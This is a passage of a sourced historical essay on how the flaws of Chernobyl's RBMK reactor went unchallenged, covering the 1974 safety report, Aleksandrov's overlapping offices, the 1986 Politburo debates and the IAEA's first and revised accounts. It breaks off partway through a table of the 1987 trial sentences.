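A designer could thus break a rule if he admitted it and the committee agreed. The people who would write the operating instructions could also see from the list where the reactor needed special care.

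### What the safety report left out

Gidroproekt based the 1974 technical safety report for Units 3 and 4 on an earlier safety report by NIKIET and a report from the Ministry of Power's nuclear department. NIKIET relied on the Kurchatov Institute's calculation methods, so when the two institutes approved the 1974 report, each was partly reviewing its own work.

Neither the report nor its supporting documents contained a list of violations. The Steinberg commission later found that the design violated eight articles of the 1974 regulations, in addition to the one that required the list, and similar articles in the 1973 provisions.

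- **Power coefficient.** The design documents contained no safety analysis of the void coefficient. Nor were there any calculations of it for power below half the normal level, although the rule covered all operating conditions.
- **Speed of shutdown.** The regulations required a fast emergency system, with an analysis of its signals. The RBMK had only its slow rods, and the documents contained no safety analysis of a fast system.
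- **Strength of shutdown.** The rods had to be able to stop the reactor under any condition, even with one of the most effective rods out of action. The designers allowed for a few effects, such as the steam in a cooling core turning back to water. They did not allow for the void coefficient changing from negative to positive as the fuel burned.
- **Alarms.** Staff had to receive a warning as a parameter neared its limit and an emergency signal when it reached it. The design had neither for the operating reactivity margin.

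Without a list of the violations, the designers did not have to propose measures to make up for them. The commission concluded that the operating instructions could not match the real reactor.

By the time the commission wrote in 1991, experiments had revealed the positive scram effect and the true size of the void coefficient, which nobody knew in 1974. The commission acknowledged that Soviet computers and programs were poor, and that the three-dimensional models needed to calculate an RBMK properly became available only shortly before the accident. An honest designer in 1974 could therefore have missed some violations.

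He could not have missed all of them. NIKIET's engineers had written that their emergency system departed from the traditional principle. Anyone could check the rods' speed and the missing alarm against the regulations without a computer.

The void coefficient is harder to judge because published accounts conflict. The IAEA's advisory group says the design documents gave it as negative, both for a new reactor and for one in regular operation. The Steinberg commission says the designers foresaw a high positive value in regular operation. The designers either made a mistaken claim, as the advisory group's account implies, or left out a property they knew about, as the commission's does.

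The scientific supervisor and the chief designer calculated what would happen in the worst accident considered in the design, in which a main pipe burst and the core lost its water. By their calculation, reactivity would rise by two beta as the water turned to steam, then fall and become negative as the core emptied, so the reactor would shut itself down. The designers therefore did not consider how to stop the reactor after a leak. Later calculations gave a rise of five beta and no self-shutdown.

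Even on the original figures, though, the void coefficient was positive over part of the range, and the added reactivity of two beta was enough to make the reactor prompt critical. That reactivity would not have appeared all at once, and the heating of the fuel would have offset some of it. Still, under the rules, the designers' own result required the explicit proof. They relied on the second half of the calculation instead and did not provide it.

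The report did argue for one unusual feature. The rules allowed part of the cooling circuit to lie outside sealed rooms if the design protected the public when a pipe there burst. At Chernobyl, pipes of 70 mm and 300 mm ran outside these rooms, and plates would direct steam from a burst pipe into the open air. The report estimated that a child nearby would receive a thyroid dose of 2.1 rem from breathing the released iodine, and it used this figure to justify the lack of a full system for confining releases. The estimate did not include the possibility that several fuel channels might burst together and lift the reactor's cover, as they did in 1986.

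### Who signed

The scientific supervisor and the chief designer approved the report, which went to three supervisory bodies and then to the government as part of the technical design.

| Date in 1975 | Who acted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | State Committee for Public Health Supervision | Approved the safety report |
| 5 March | Nuclear department of the state committee for mining safety | Approved the safety report |
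| 18 May | State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety | Approved the safety report |
| 30 September | State Committee on Construction and Gosplan | Sent the technical design to the Council of Ministers |
| 1 December | Council of Ministers | Approved the technical design |

All three supervisory bodies had signed their approvals before the July 1975 resolution confirmed that the rules applied to these units. Nobody needed to withdraw an approval, but the government did not approve the design until December, so there was still time to ask for the missing list.

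The signature of 18 May mattered most because only that committee could authorise a violation. By one of the commission's two accounts, the committee still belonged to Minsredmash. If so, any committee official who asked for the list would have been asking his own ministry to admit that a reactor it had commissioned and approved broke the rules.

The public health and mining-safety committees were outside Minsredmash, and the Ministry of Power, which would run the station, had its own reasons to want a safe reactor. None of them is on record as asking why a design from 1967 needed no exemption from rules written in 1973 and 1974. An empty list of exemptions could mean that the reactor complied or that nobody had checked. Staff at the Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET could most easily have told which was true, but both institutes had already approved the report.

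Aleksandrov could also have bypassed the committee by asking the interdepartmental council he chaired to order a comparison of the RBMK with the new rules. The council included five ministers or heads of state committees and the heads of 19 research and design organisations.

The government approved the technical design for Units 3 and 4 on 1 December 1975. The day before, a fuel channel had burst at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, and released radioactive material. Staff there had been running the reactor with a reactivity margin well below 15 rods, but the official explanation was a manufacturing defect.

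## Aleksandrov as Academy president and advocate of the reactor programme, 1975 to 1986

The Academy of Sciences elected Aleksandrov president in 1975, the year the government approved the design of Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. He was 72, and he stayed on as director of the Kurchatov Institute. The foreword to Gagarinsky's article calls this combination of posts unique in the country's science.

In *Former Academy President Aleksandrov on Chernobyl, Sakharov*, an interview for the weekly *Ogonyok* (Beletskaya, 1990), Aleksandrov said he had not wanted to be Academy president. He said the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, always discussed the candidate and would probably have appointed him itself if the Academy's members had not voted by secret ballot. He asked two senior party leaders, Dmitry Ustinov and Mikhail Suslov, not to involve him, but both refused. The outgoing president,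 Mstislav Keldysh, finally persuaded him. Aleksandrov recalled that 168 of 180 members voted for his second term, as they had for his first.

The presidency gave Aleksandrov no new formal power over reactors, since the Academy was not among the bodies that approved the RBMK's safety report. But a minister who wanted a second opinion on a reactor from physicists outside the nuclear industry would have turned to the Academy, and after 1975 its president also led the institute that had already given its opinion.

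The presidency also took up his time. He started a state programme in microelectronics, backed a new laser research centre and helped create the Academy's department of computing. He had to manage feuds between academicians, whom he compared to bears in one den. In 1976, with the RBMK programme well under way, he called nuclear ships the main work of his life.

### What his offices were for

| Post or body | Period | Did it promote reactors or judge them? |
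|---|---|---|
| Director of the Kurchatov Institute, and scientific supervisor of the main power reactors | Director from 1960 | Both. The institute proposed reactor types and approved safety reports. |
| Chair of the nuclear industry's scientific and technical council | From 1960; end date unclear | Both. The council reviewed designs for the ministry that had ordered them. |
| Chair of the Interdepartmental Technical Council on Nuclear Power Stations | 1971 to autumn 1986 | Both. The council set technical policy for the whole programme. |
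| President of the Academy of Sciences | 1975 to 1986 | Promoted them, through his speeches and articles. He could also have asked for an outside judgement. |
| Member of the party's Central Committee | Including his years as president | Promoted them, as part of the leadership that adopted the programme. |

According to Gagarinsky, the interdepartmental council also included ten full or corresponding members of the Academy, so it brought together the power ministry, the designers and the scientists. In any of these posts where Aleksandrov had to judge reactors, he also had to get them built.

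Aleksandrov used his rank against bad workmanship. He told Beletskaya that an attendant at the Kola station noticed steam coming from a pipe. A crack was spreading along a weld in a gate valve, because the factory had laid an iron rod in the joint and covered it with metal. Somebody had written on the drawing that the part was exempt from X-ray inspection. The staff found 12 valves with such welds. Aleksandrov and Slavsky, the minister in charge of Minsredmash, took the matter to the Council of Ministers, which investigated but punished nobody at the factory. Workers rewelded the valves.

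At the Leningrad station, staff stopped a turbogenerator that was vibrating dangerously. Aleksandrov thought it would have broken up within another 15 to 20 seconds, and inspectors found the same flaw in seven machines. He said the government set up state supervision of nuclear power after such cases. If so, its founders were thinking of badly made components. Neither story concerned reactor physics, which was his institute's responsibility, and he did not tell Beletskaya of any occasion when he had taken a fault in reactor physics to the government.

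### What he said about safety

*Chernobyl Notebook* (Medvedev, 1989) collects several reassurances that Soviet officials gave the public. Grigory Medvedev was a nuclear engineer who had worked at Chernobyl and later in the power ministry, and he wrote to expose the industry. He quotes Aleksandrov's remarks to the Academy's annual assembly in 1974, a year before Aleksandrov became its president. Aleksandrov said that critics called nuclear power dangerous and warned of radioactive pollution, and he asked what kind of pollution there would be after a nuclear war.

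Medvedev found the logic amazing. The comparison left out how likely an accident was and how bad it might be. But Aleksandrov had spent three decades on plutonium reactors and submarines, and judging a hazard by comparing it with a much larger danger was familiar to him.

As Academy president, Aleksandrov had a national audience. *Esoteric Policy Debate* (1985), a study of how Soviet and East German specialists argued about nuclear safety, cites articles he wrote in the government newspaper *Izvestiia* on 4 May 1976, 11 April 1979 and 21 February 1981. The last appeared three days before *Pravda* printed Leonid Brezhnev's report to the 26th party congress. Aleksandrov also spoke at party congresses. In *Chernobyl*, a history of the disaster, Serhii Plokhy describes Aleksandrov's address on scientific and technological development to the congress of early 1986, about two months before the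 explosion.

The *Izvestiia* article of April 1979 came out two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost its cooling water and its core was badly damaged. Soviet newspapers reported the accident within days, but according to Medvedev the technical details went into an internal bulletin, and even engineers in his own department received only fragments that did not contradict the official view of nuclear safety. In June Aleksandrov published another article, on scientific progress and nuclear power, in the *World Marxist Review*, a journal for communist parties abroad.

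Aleksandrov was less confident among colleagues. Medvedev writes that about a year before Chernobyl, Aleksandrov told party activists at the power ministry, "God is still sparing us, comrades", meaning that the country had not yet had an accident like Three Mile Island. Medvedev cites no document for the remark, but Beletskaya recalled hearing Aleksandrov warn, before 1980, that station staff were growing careless because God was merciful and there had been no serious accidents. He had proposed an international school for operators at Obninsk, but it never opened.

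He warned privately about operators and complained to the government about factories. Both concerns were reasonable, since the industry was growing quickly and was short of trained people. But they fitted his view that the reactor itself was sound and that the people who built and ran it might cause problems, a view he kept after the accident.

### The samovar on Red Square

Writers often quote Aleksandrov as saying that an RBMK was as safe as a samovar, the metal urn in which Russians boil water for tea, and could stand on Red Square. Searches in Russian and English found no speech, article or interview from before the accident that contains the remark.

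The later versions also differ. Odynova (2011), in *The Moscow Times*, writes that Aleksandrov boasted it would be safe to build a nuclear station "even in the Kremlin", but gives no date or occasion. IFRF's *Lessons and doubts from the Chernobyl disaster* includes the samovar remark but attributes it to the reactor's designers. Medvedev does not quote the line among the reassurances that open his notebook, although he had good reason to use something so damaging.

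Other officials said similar things. Nikolai Sinev, deputy chairman of the state committee for atomic energy, told the public that reactors were ordinary furnaces and their operators were stokers. The academician Mikhail Styrikovich wrote in *Ogonyok* in 1980 that nuclear stations were "perfectly safe". Aleksandrov may have made the samovar remark without anyone writing it down at the time, or it may be a later condensation of such statements, attributed to the most famous figure. Either way, it is poor evidence of what he believed. He told Beletskaya that he had often taken his children, and later his grandchildren, to the start-up of nuclear stations, which suggests that he trusted them.

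### Dollezhal and Koryakin in *Kommunist*

In September 1979 *Kommunist*, the party's theoretical journal, published an article by Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, and Yuri Koryakin on the achievements and problems of nuclear electricity. They questioned the policy of putting most nuclear stations in the densely populated European part of the country, and favoured large complexes in remote regions, where reactors could stand beside the plants that made and reprocessed their fuel.

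Specialists already knew the idea. *Nuclear-energy complexes and the economic and ecological problems of nuclear power development* (Dollezhal, Bobolovich and colleagues, 1977), with Koryakin among its ten authors, had discussed it two years earlier in the industry's main journal, whose English edition is *Soviet Atomic Energy* (Vol. 43, No. 5). The same volume carried an article by Aleksandrov and Dollezhal on the development of channel reactors, the class to which the RBMK belongs, and one on the safety of such reactors by a group under I. Ya. Emelyanov, who had also co-written the paper on complexes. Dollezhal could therefore promote the RBMK with Aleksandrov while doubting the policy on where to build it.

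Publication in *Kommunist*, only six months after Three Mile Island, brought the question before party officials who did not read engineering journals. It also means someone senior in the party was willing to let the argument be heard.

The article dealt with the location of reactors and did not criticise their design. An RBMK in Siberia would have had the same slow control rods and void coefficient as one near Kiev, and Dollezhal had little reason to attack his own design. But distance matters most for a reactor without full containment, because it is the main protection the public has left if the core breaks open. *Esoteric Policy Debate* takes its title from a way of arguing in which insiders understand more than the words state. An informed reader could have taken a plea for remote sites as a comment on what might escape from the stations.

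No direct reply by Aleksandrov is known, but the programme the government adopted the next year took the opposite approach. Gagarinsky writes that it called for 67 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity between 1981 and 1990 and for nuclear stations to supply all the growth in electricity production in the European part of the country.

Meanwhile, the Kurchatov Institute was promoting reactors that would only heat buildings. These had to be close to cities, since hot water loses heat when piped over long distances. The case for them was economic, because the country burned one and a half times as much fuel for hot water and low-temperature steam as for electricity. Construction of the first station began in January 1982, a few kilometres east of Gorky's city limits, and another was begun at Voronezh in 1983. Specialists disagreed about these sites. *Esoteric Policy Debate* lists some technical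 articles that seem to accept stations near cities and others that were more cautious, including two with Sidorenko as an author.

Dollezhal does not seem to have suffered for the article. The Academy's journals published tributes to him that autumn and the following year. In January 1980 he and Koryakin wrote about Soviet nuclear power for the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Pilat, an analyst at the Library of Congress, recommended both their piece and Aleksandrov's article in the *World Marxist Review*.

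Another academician, Pyotr Kapitsa, published an article on energy and physics in the Academy's own journal, *Vestnik*, in 1976. *Esoteric Policy Debate* draws on this article too. Beria had dismissed Kapitsa as head of his institute in 1946 and Aleksandrov had replaced him, though Kapitsa later got the post back. The article's publication suggests that Aleksandrov, as Academy president, was not determined to silence discussion.

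### How much his authority mattered

The case against Aleksandrov depends less on censorship than on the lack of anyone else to whom critics could appeal. A physicist at the Kurchatov Institute who doubted the RBMK could go to his director, the interdepartmental council, the Academy or a member of the Central Committee, but he would find Aleksandrov at each of them. Russian Life (2016) quotes the historian David Marples as writing that several of the institute's scientists expressed concern about the reactor. One former employee, Glushchenko, told Odynova that he had foreseen the accident but that it "wasn't in my power to do anything". He said this 25 years after the accident, and hindsight may have shaped his account.

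Concentrating authority in Aleksandrov also made people who had no doubts about the RBMK less likely to examine it. The council had about 30 other members, including ministers who could have asked for a fresh examination of the reactor. They had little reason to do so when the chairman was the country's most senior scientist and had supervised almost all of its reactors.

However, the government had ordered eight RBMKs nine years before Aleksandrov became president, and the ministries had chosen the type for Chernobyl in 1969. They continued to want reactors for their own reasons. In July 1979 the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to a Harvard physicist about a conversation with the head of the Soviet power ministry. The chairman thought it clear that the Soviets were moving ahead and had more or less standardised on a 1,000-megawatt pressurised-water reactor with a full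 concrete containment, which was the VVER. A Soviet minister talking to an American regulator four months after Three Mile Island would naturally have described his best reactor, and RBMKs remained in the plan. Still, the letter suggests that the power ministry had its own preferences and was not simply following the Kurchatov Institute.

Aleksandrov's influence also had limits outside his own field. When the state exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to Gorky, Aleksandrov asked Ustinov whether Sakharov could return, and Ustinov said there was no hope. Aleksandrov did resist pressure to expel Sakharov from the Academy. The KGB also sent a note urging a halt to tests of a blood substitute that one of the Academy's institutes had developed. Aleksandrov did not consider the KGB an authority on science and set up two commissions of scientists, but several members gave way. The authorities banned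 the work, and Feliks Beloyartsev, who had led the research, killed himself.

Even the nuclear programme did not follow Aleksandrov's wishes for long. Robert Campbell notes in *Soviet Energy Technologies* that Soviet nuclear capacity had grown relatively slowly despite ample resources and high priority. Of the capacity planned in 1980, the industry completed about 29 gigawatts, some of it in other countries.

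The ministries would therefore very probably have built nuclear stations under any president of the Academy, but that does not explain why nobody corrected the RBMK. The stations' owners wanted electricity and might have objected to stopping reactors for repairs, but a safer shutdown system did not threaten the programme. The work needed the scientific supervisor's physics and approval, and he was the person best placed to demand it. Gagarinsky writes that, within about a year of the accident, fairly simple technical measures at every RBMK had removed the possibility of a second Chernobyl. Aleksandrov, by then 83, took an active part in finding these measures.

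## How the accident was explained in 1986 and 1987

The staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing a source of emergency electricity when the reactor exploded. If the unit lost its power supply, the pumps that cooled the core would have no electricity until diesel generators started. The staff hoped that a turbine still spinning after they shut off its steam could power the pumps until then. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the station had tried this in 1985, but the turbine's voltage fell too quickly. This time the staff had two new voltage regulator designs to test.

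### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

The chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, approved the test programme, and his deputy, Anatoly Dyatlov, ran the test. The test was to run at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, less than a third of full power. Nobody at the station cleared the programme with the Kurchatov Institute, the chief designer, the general designer or the inspectorate, so the institute had no chance to object as scientific supervisor.

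| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:00 | Operators begin to lower the power before planned maintenance. |
| 14:00 | They disconnect the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. The grid needs electricity, so the unit stays at half power until late evening. |
| 23:10 | They start lowering the power again. |
| 26 April, 00:28 | The power, about 720 megawatts a few minutes earlier, falls to 30 during a switch between control systems. |
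| About 01:00 | Operators get the power back up to 200 megawatts but no higher. |
| 01:03 and 01:07 | They start the two standby cooling pumps, so that all eight are running. |
| 01:23:04 | They close the turbine's steam valves. Four of the pumps begin to slow down. |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the shutdown button, AZ-5. |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show that the power is too high and rising too fast. The explosion follows within seconds. |

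After the power fell, xenon built up in the fuel, the graphite cooled, and steam in the core decreased. All three lowered the reactivity, so the operators had to withdraw control rods to keep the chain reaction going. From 01:03 the extra pumps pushed more water through the core, which reduced the steam further, so the operators had to withdraw more rods. According to a later calculation from the station's records, the operating reactivity margin was about eight rods by 01:22:30, below the 15 at which the rules required a shutdown.

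By 01:23 the water entering the core was almost boiling, so a small disturbance could fill the channels with steam. With hardly any rods in the core, that steam would add a great deal of reactivity. The slowing pumps caused such a disturbance. When the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the descending rods added more reactivity at the bottom of the core, which is known as the positive scram effect. Estimates of the peak power range from 140 to 400 times the normal maximum.

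Engineers have not settled whether the steam or the rods started the final rise in power. The IAEA's advisory group wrote in 1992 that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor. It also listed other events that could have destroyed the reactor in the state it was in, such as a failed pump or a broken fuel channel, and asked whether it mattered which weakness had come first. It mattered a good deal for the official explanation, because if the shutdown system set off the explosion, the designers had helped to cause the accident, whatever the operators had done beforehand.

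### Who investigated

The first official version did not blame the operators. According to the record of the Politburo session on 28 April, Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary for heavy industry and energy, said that all the work had followed the rules and that specialists suspected a hydrogen explosion. A day later Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, ordered an inquiry into the causes and said the fault probably lay with the "subjective factor", meaning people, rather than the equipment. Investigators did not recover most of the unit's recording tapes until June.

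Boris Shcherbina, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, led the government commission. The published excerpts from its report do not list the members, so we cannot say what share of them came from the bodies that had designed or approved the reactor. But the main bodies among these all had people close to the inquiry.

- **Kurchatov Institute.** Legasov had been a member of the government commission from the first day.
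- **Minsredmash.** Alexander Meshkov, its first deputy minister, helped to cool the wrecked unit and then took part in the investigation of the causes.
- **NIKIET.** Its deputy director, I. Ya. Emelyanov, had led the control system's design team and defended the reactor at the commission's meetings.
- **The interdepartmental council.** The commission drew on its conclusions, and Aleksandrov was still its chairman.

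Few people outside these bodies could have calculated how an RBMK behaved, so any inquiry would have needed them. The commission also asked a separate group of experts to assess the reactor, and their assessment was severe. Gorbachev still distrusted the specialists. On 5 June he told the Politburo that the commission's work worried him and that he would not accept excuses presented as professional calculations.

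Aleksandrov remained an adviser to the government. The National Security Archive's *Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986) lists him among the guests at the first meeting of the group that managed the emergency, on 29 April. In June an Aleksandrov, presumably the Academy's president, signed advice with the health minister and the head of the weather service. The advice, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), allowed children and pregnant women to return to 237 settlements where the calculated first-year dose would not exceed 10 rem. The government was therefore relying on his judgement of the accident's consequences while its commission examined what part his institute had played in causing it.

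### The Politburo meeting of 3 July 1986

Two records of the meeting are available in English. The fuller one, the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), translates excerpts from the official working copy, which a former head of the Russian state archives published in 2000. The other, *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), is a summary of the speeches, mainly Gorbachev's, by one of his aides. Both have gaps, and they sometimes differ in detail.

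Shcherbina reported that gross violations of the rules by staff and serious flaws in the reactor caused the accident. He called these causes "not equivalent" and said the staff's mistakes were the main one. He held the station's managers and the Ministry of Power chiefly responsible, and said that Minsredmash, NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute also bore responsibility.

He was nevertheless specific about the reactor's flaws. He called the positive void coefficient the main one and said it had proved twice as high as the design predicted. The shutdown rods could make matters worse as they began to enter the core. The operators had no continuous reading of how many rods were in the core, and no automatic system shut the reactor down when its power was too low. The expert group had found the RBMK incompatible with modern safety requirements and warned that an international inspection would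 "ostracize" it.

Shcherbina also reported that Soviet nuclear units had made 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the previous five years, 381 of them at RBMK stations and 104 at Chernobyl. He attributed 35 of Chernobyl's 104 to staff negligence. About two-thirds therefore had other causes, which fits poorly with a report that blamed the staff first.

The station's former director, Viktor Bryukhanov, said he had not known about the test. He said he had been confident in the emergency button and did not know why the rules set a limit of 15 rods. He also said nobody had told the station about a similar accident at Leningrad in 1975. Asked why the operators had broken the rules, he said he did not understand it.

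The ministries blamed each other. Speaking for Minsredmash, Slavsky called the reactor good and durable and the experiment senseless. He said that Aleksandrov had led the scientific discussions of the emergency protection system, and that the reactor was therefore safe if operators followed the rules. He also claimed, wrongly, that submarines used the same type of reactor. Theirs were cooled by pressurised water. Meshkov agreed that the reactor was safe if the rules were followed. Gorbachev asked why, in that case, Meshkov had signed a document proposing to stop building RBMKs, and accused him of defending his professional pride.

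Gennady Shasharin, a deputy minister of power, conceded that the staff had caused the accident but said the reactor's physics had determined its scale. Anatoly Majorets, the minister, said the RBMK would never meet the requirements for safe operation and that such an accident was bound to happen sooner or later.

An official of the inspectorate said that the design's positive steam and temperature effects were known when it was approved. His statement carries some weight because he was admitting a failure of his own organisation, which had never gone back to study the danger. It supports the Steinberg commission's later finding that the designers expected a positive void coefficient.

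Legasov took a middle position. He said the reactor fell short of Soviet and international requirements, its weak spot had been known for 15 years, and he was personally to blame for not monitoring the reactor. But he would not call it a bad machine, since its concept was 25 years old. Gorbachev reminded the meeting that Legasov had signed an article in *Pravda* calling nuclear power a benchmark of safety.

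### Aleksandrov and Dollezhal at the meeting

According to *Июль 1986 года*, the Gorbachev Foundation's chronicle of that month, Aleksandrov took part in the discussion. Neither record includes his speech, so his position has to be inferred from what others said.

- Gorbachev said Aleksandrov had told him that theoretical research on the reactor had stopped for lack of money, and that he was suffering over the accident "although he bears great blame".
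- Majorets reported Aleksandrov's view that engineers could improve the RBMK, and asked what the country should do until then.
- Shasharin said that officials had known the reactor was unreliable, though nobody had put it on paper, because there was great resistance and "Aleksandrov was opposed".

Shasharin's remark is the most damaging, but he was under attack and had just said that the ministry did not know the reactor could run away. He did not explain exactly what Aleksandrov had opposed. Aleksandrov's complaint about research money is harder to judge. If it is true, he knew that studies he considered necessary had not been done, yet his institute continued to support the reactor.

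Among the other speakers, Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, said the leadership had exalted Slavsky and Aleksandrov too much and had relaxed its supervision. Filipp Bobkov of the KGB said, without naming anyone, that the fate of nuclear power should not be in one person's hands.

Dollezhal fared better at the meeting than his institute did. Gorbachev recalled the 1979 article in *Kommunist* and said that the authorities had judged Dollezhal incompetent and humiliated him at a press conference in front of foreign reporters. This account is hard to reconcile with the official tributes of 1979 and 1980, though both could be true. Dolgikh confirmed that the two ministries had dismissed the warnings as unfounded. But the article had not criticised the RBMK, and Shcherbina named Dollezhal and Emelyanov as the designers who had failed to make the reactor safe.

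Emelyanov had instead suggested to the commission that a pump had failed or a pipe had burst in the cooling circuit. Shcherbina rejected this because all the pumps were still in place, and accused him of trying to avoid responsibility. Emelyanov's explanation would have shifted attention from the control rods, which NIKIET had designed.

### What the leadership decided and what it announced

The commission proposed that the government stop planning new RBMK stations but finish six units already under construction at Kursk, Chernobyl and Smolensk. Ryzhkov wanted a separate ministry for nuclear power, full access for the inspectorate, and an interdepartmental council that was no longer under Slavsky.

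Gorbachev chose a public explanation that several speakers had already given, which blamed the staff for the accident and the design for its scale. This assumed that the reactor's flaws only made an existing accident worse. If the control rods had started the runaway, the design was also to blame for the accident itself.

Majorets pointed out that foreign specialists had already modelled the accident and asked whether the Soviet Union should "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev replied in his closing speech that only military matters should stay secret and that the country would lose if it did not tell everything. He also told his colleagues not to hurry to publish anything about the meeting. The published excerpts contain no instruction to hide the rod defect, but several pages of the discussion are missing.

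*Pravda* reported on the meeting on 20 July. *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, an NZPA-Reuter news agency report on the Soviet statement, gives the cause as "a series of gross breaches" of the operating rules by station workers and mentions no fault in the reactor. It also quotes a Soviet expert who had said the week before that the country would keep building reactors of this type with better safety measures.

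The punishments extended beyond the station. The leadership dismissed Meshkov, Shasharin, Emelyanov and Yevgeny Kulov, the head of the inspectorate. It reprimanded Majorets, who had been minister only since March 1985, and expelled Bryukhanov from the party. A careful reader could have guessed from the dismissals of Meshkov and Emelyanov that something was wrong with the design. Slavsky and Aleksandrov were not on the published list. Gorbachev had proposed only that the Politburo draw their attention to their failings, which in Aleksandrov's case meant telling him he too was to blame.

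### The Vienna meeting and INSAG-1

At an IAEA review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986, Soviet scientists and engineers led by Legasov presented the first published account of the accident. Until then, foreign specialists had worked from incomplete descriptions of the RBMK.

The Soviet experts said that an uncontrolled rise in reactivity had destroyed the reactor. They acknowledged that the reactor's void and power coefficients had made this possible, but said that the operators had inadvertently created the conditions for it while preparing the test. They described the accident as an unlikely coincidence of many violations. They had reconstructed it with a computer model, which they adjusted to fit sparse and inaccurate readings from the plant.

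The IAEA's safety advisory group used this evidence for its report, INSAG-1, which appeared in September. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to construct alternatives, although it recognised that others were possible. It had no evidence with which to judge whether the operating rules suited the reactor. It warned that a report prepared in so short a time was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

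INSAG-7 corrected many of the details in 1992, after the Steinberg commission and a second Soviet group under A. A. Abagyan had reported. The table compares the two accounts and includes Nuclear Engineering International's description of the rule on pumps.

| Subject | Account of 1986 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Normal safety procedures forbade it | No design document, regulation or operating instruction forbade it, though one should have |
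| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | Operator error | No operator error as such; the cause is unknown and may have been faulty equipment |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's permission, which he had given |
| Running eight pumps | A violation | The rules allowed eight pumps, but the flow of water exceeded the limit |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Done at 01:23:04; the shutdown "would have saved the reactor" | Done at 00:43, as the procedures allowed; the claim that it would have saved the reactor seems invalid |
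| Protection against low water in the steam drums | Disabled at 01:19 | Changed at 00:36, with a second level of protection still working |
| Reactivity margin | Below the required minimum | Confirmed, but the operators probably did not know the figure or its importance for safety |
| Shutdown rods | No mention that they could add reactivity | They could, and this may have been decisive |

Closing the turbine's steam valves would normally have triggered an automatic shutdown, and INSAG-1 assumed that this shutdown would have worked. But the rods would have started from the same positions as in the actual shutdown, with the same water beneath their displacers, so the explosion would probably have happened 39 seconds earlier.

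Some of the corrections count against the operators. The unit ran at half power for about 11 hours, much of that time without its emergency cooling, and the test programme had not planned for such a delay. The advisory group thought that running without emergency cooling showed a lack of safety culture, although it had no effect on the accident. The operators also let the reactivity margin fall far below the limit, and Soviet reports found that it had been too low for several hours on 25 April as well. Operators who followed the limit would have shut down the reactor even if they did not understand the reason for it.

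### What the Soviet side already knew

The claim about 700 megawatts came from oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the Vienna meeting. On 3 July, Shcherbina had told the Politburo that a regulation "now" required an immediate shutdown if the power fell to that level, referring to a rule introduced after the accident. The experts may have mentioned the new rule and their listeners mistaken it for an old one, or the experts may have let the misunderstanding stand. In either case, INSAG-1 accused the operators of breaking a rule that did not exist on the night of the test.

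Engineers had measured the rod defect at the Ignalina station in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer had written to the other RBMK stations about it. Shcherbina described it to the Politburo seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, though in muddled terms, as an increase in the void coefficient.

The repairs are further evidence. Within six weeks of the explosion the authorities had issued corrective measures for the other RBMKs. By 3 July the list included the following:

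1. At least 30 rods had to remain in the core, inserted to a depth of 1.2 m.
2. First-generation reactors would receive 30 additional absorbers in place of fuel.
3. The stations would double the reactivity margin, to 43 to 48 rods in first-generation reactors and 53 to 58 in the second.
4. The fuel's enrichment would rise from 2 to 2.4 per cent, and the fuel would leave the core earlier.

The 1.2 m depth in the first item matches the defect, because lowering a rod that far in advance pushed out nearly all of the 1.25 m of water below its displacer and left hardly any for a later shutdown to displace. The other measures reduced the void coefficient. Whoever drew up the list understood both faults, and the commission accepted that correcting them would make the stations less economical.

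In a later report, the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, compared the possible explanations of the accident and found that only the one involving the rods' displacers fitted the data. Its analysis therefore made a design fault central to the accident, while INSAG-1, which did not mention the fault, continued to circulate.

The Soviet delegation left out the defect but provided enough accurate data for foreign analysts to find it. The delegation had described the positions of the rods and the distribution of power in the core, with one peak near the top and another near the bottom. The fuel at the ends of the core had burned less, which implied a smaller void coefficient than analysts had first assumed. With the smaller figure, some of them could not reproduce the rise in power that the Soviet experts had published. They looked for another source of reactivity and found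 it in the rods. The IAEA's advisory group believed that Western analysts were the first to suggest this publicly.

The IAEA meeting in Vienna was a success for the government. On 2 October Gorbachev told the Politburo that Chernobyl had since stopped being an active theme of anti-Soviet propaganda. At the same session he said that the reactors still running remained dangerous, and complained that the country had sent no delegates to international conferences on reactor safety for ten years.

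### Aleksandrov leaves office

Gorbachev had brought up Aleksandrov's position in the Politburo on 22 May 1986. He said that the Kurchatov Institute had worked for years without anyone in the leadership knowing what happened there, and that an inspection after Chernobyl had revealed a dangerous monopoly. He said that Aleksandrov, who was both the institute's director and the Academy's president, had drawn everything to himself. According to Gorbachev, Aleksandrov now said that the changes should begin with himself. Gorbachev called him a dear and respected comrade but blamed the accident partly on 40 years of friendship among the men in charge.

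Aleksandrov left the presidency of the Academy in October 1986, and Guri Marchuk, a mathematician, succeeded him. He also gave up the chair of the interdepartmental council that autumn. He was 83, so the accident may only have affected the timing of a retirement that was already near. He remained director of the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the physics of the remaining RBMKs, until 1988, almost two years after the explosion.

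### The trial and the first admission

The trial of the station's staff opened in the town of Chernobyl on 7 July 1987. The Politburo had discussed in April whether to admit journalists, who could ultimately attend only the opening and the verdict. The main charge was violating safety rules at an explosion-prone enterprise, although officials had long told the public that this type of plant could not explode.

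On 29 July the court sentenced all six defendants.

| Defendant | Post at the time of the accident | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Bryukhanov | Station director | 10 years |
| Nikolai Fomin | Chief engineer | 10 years |
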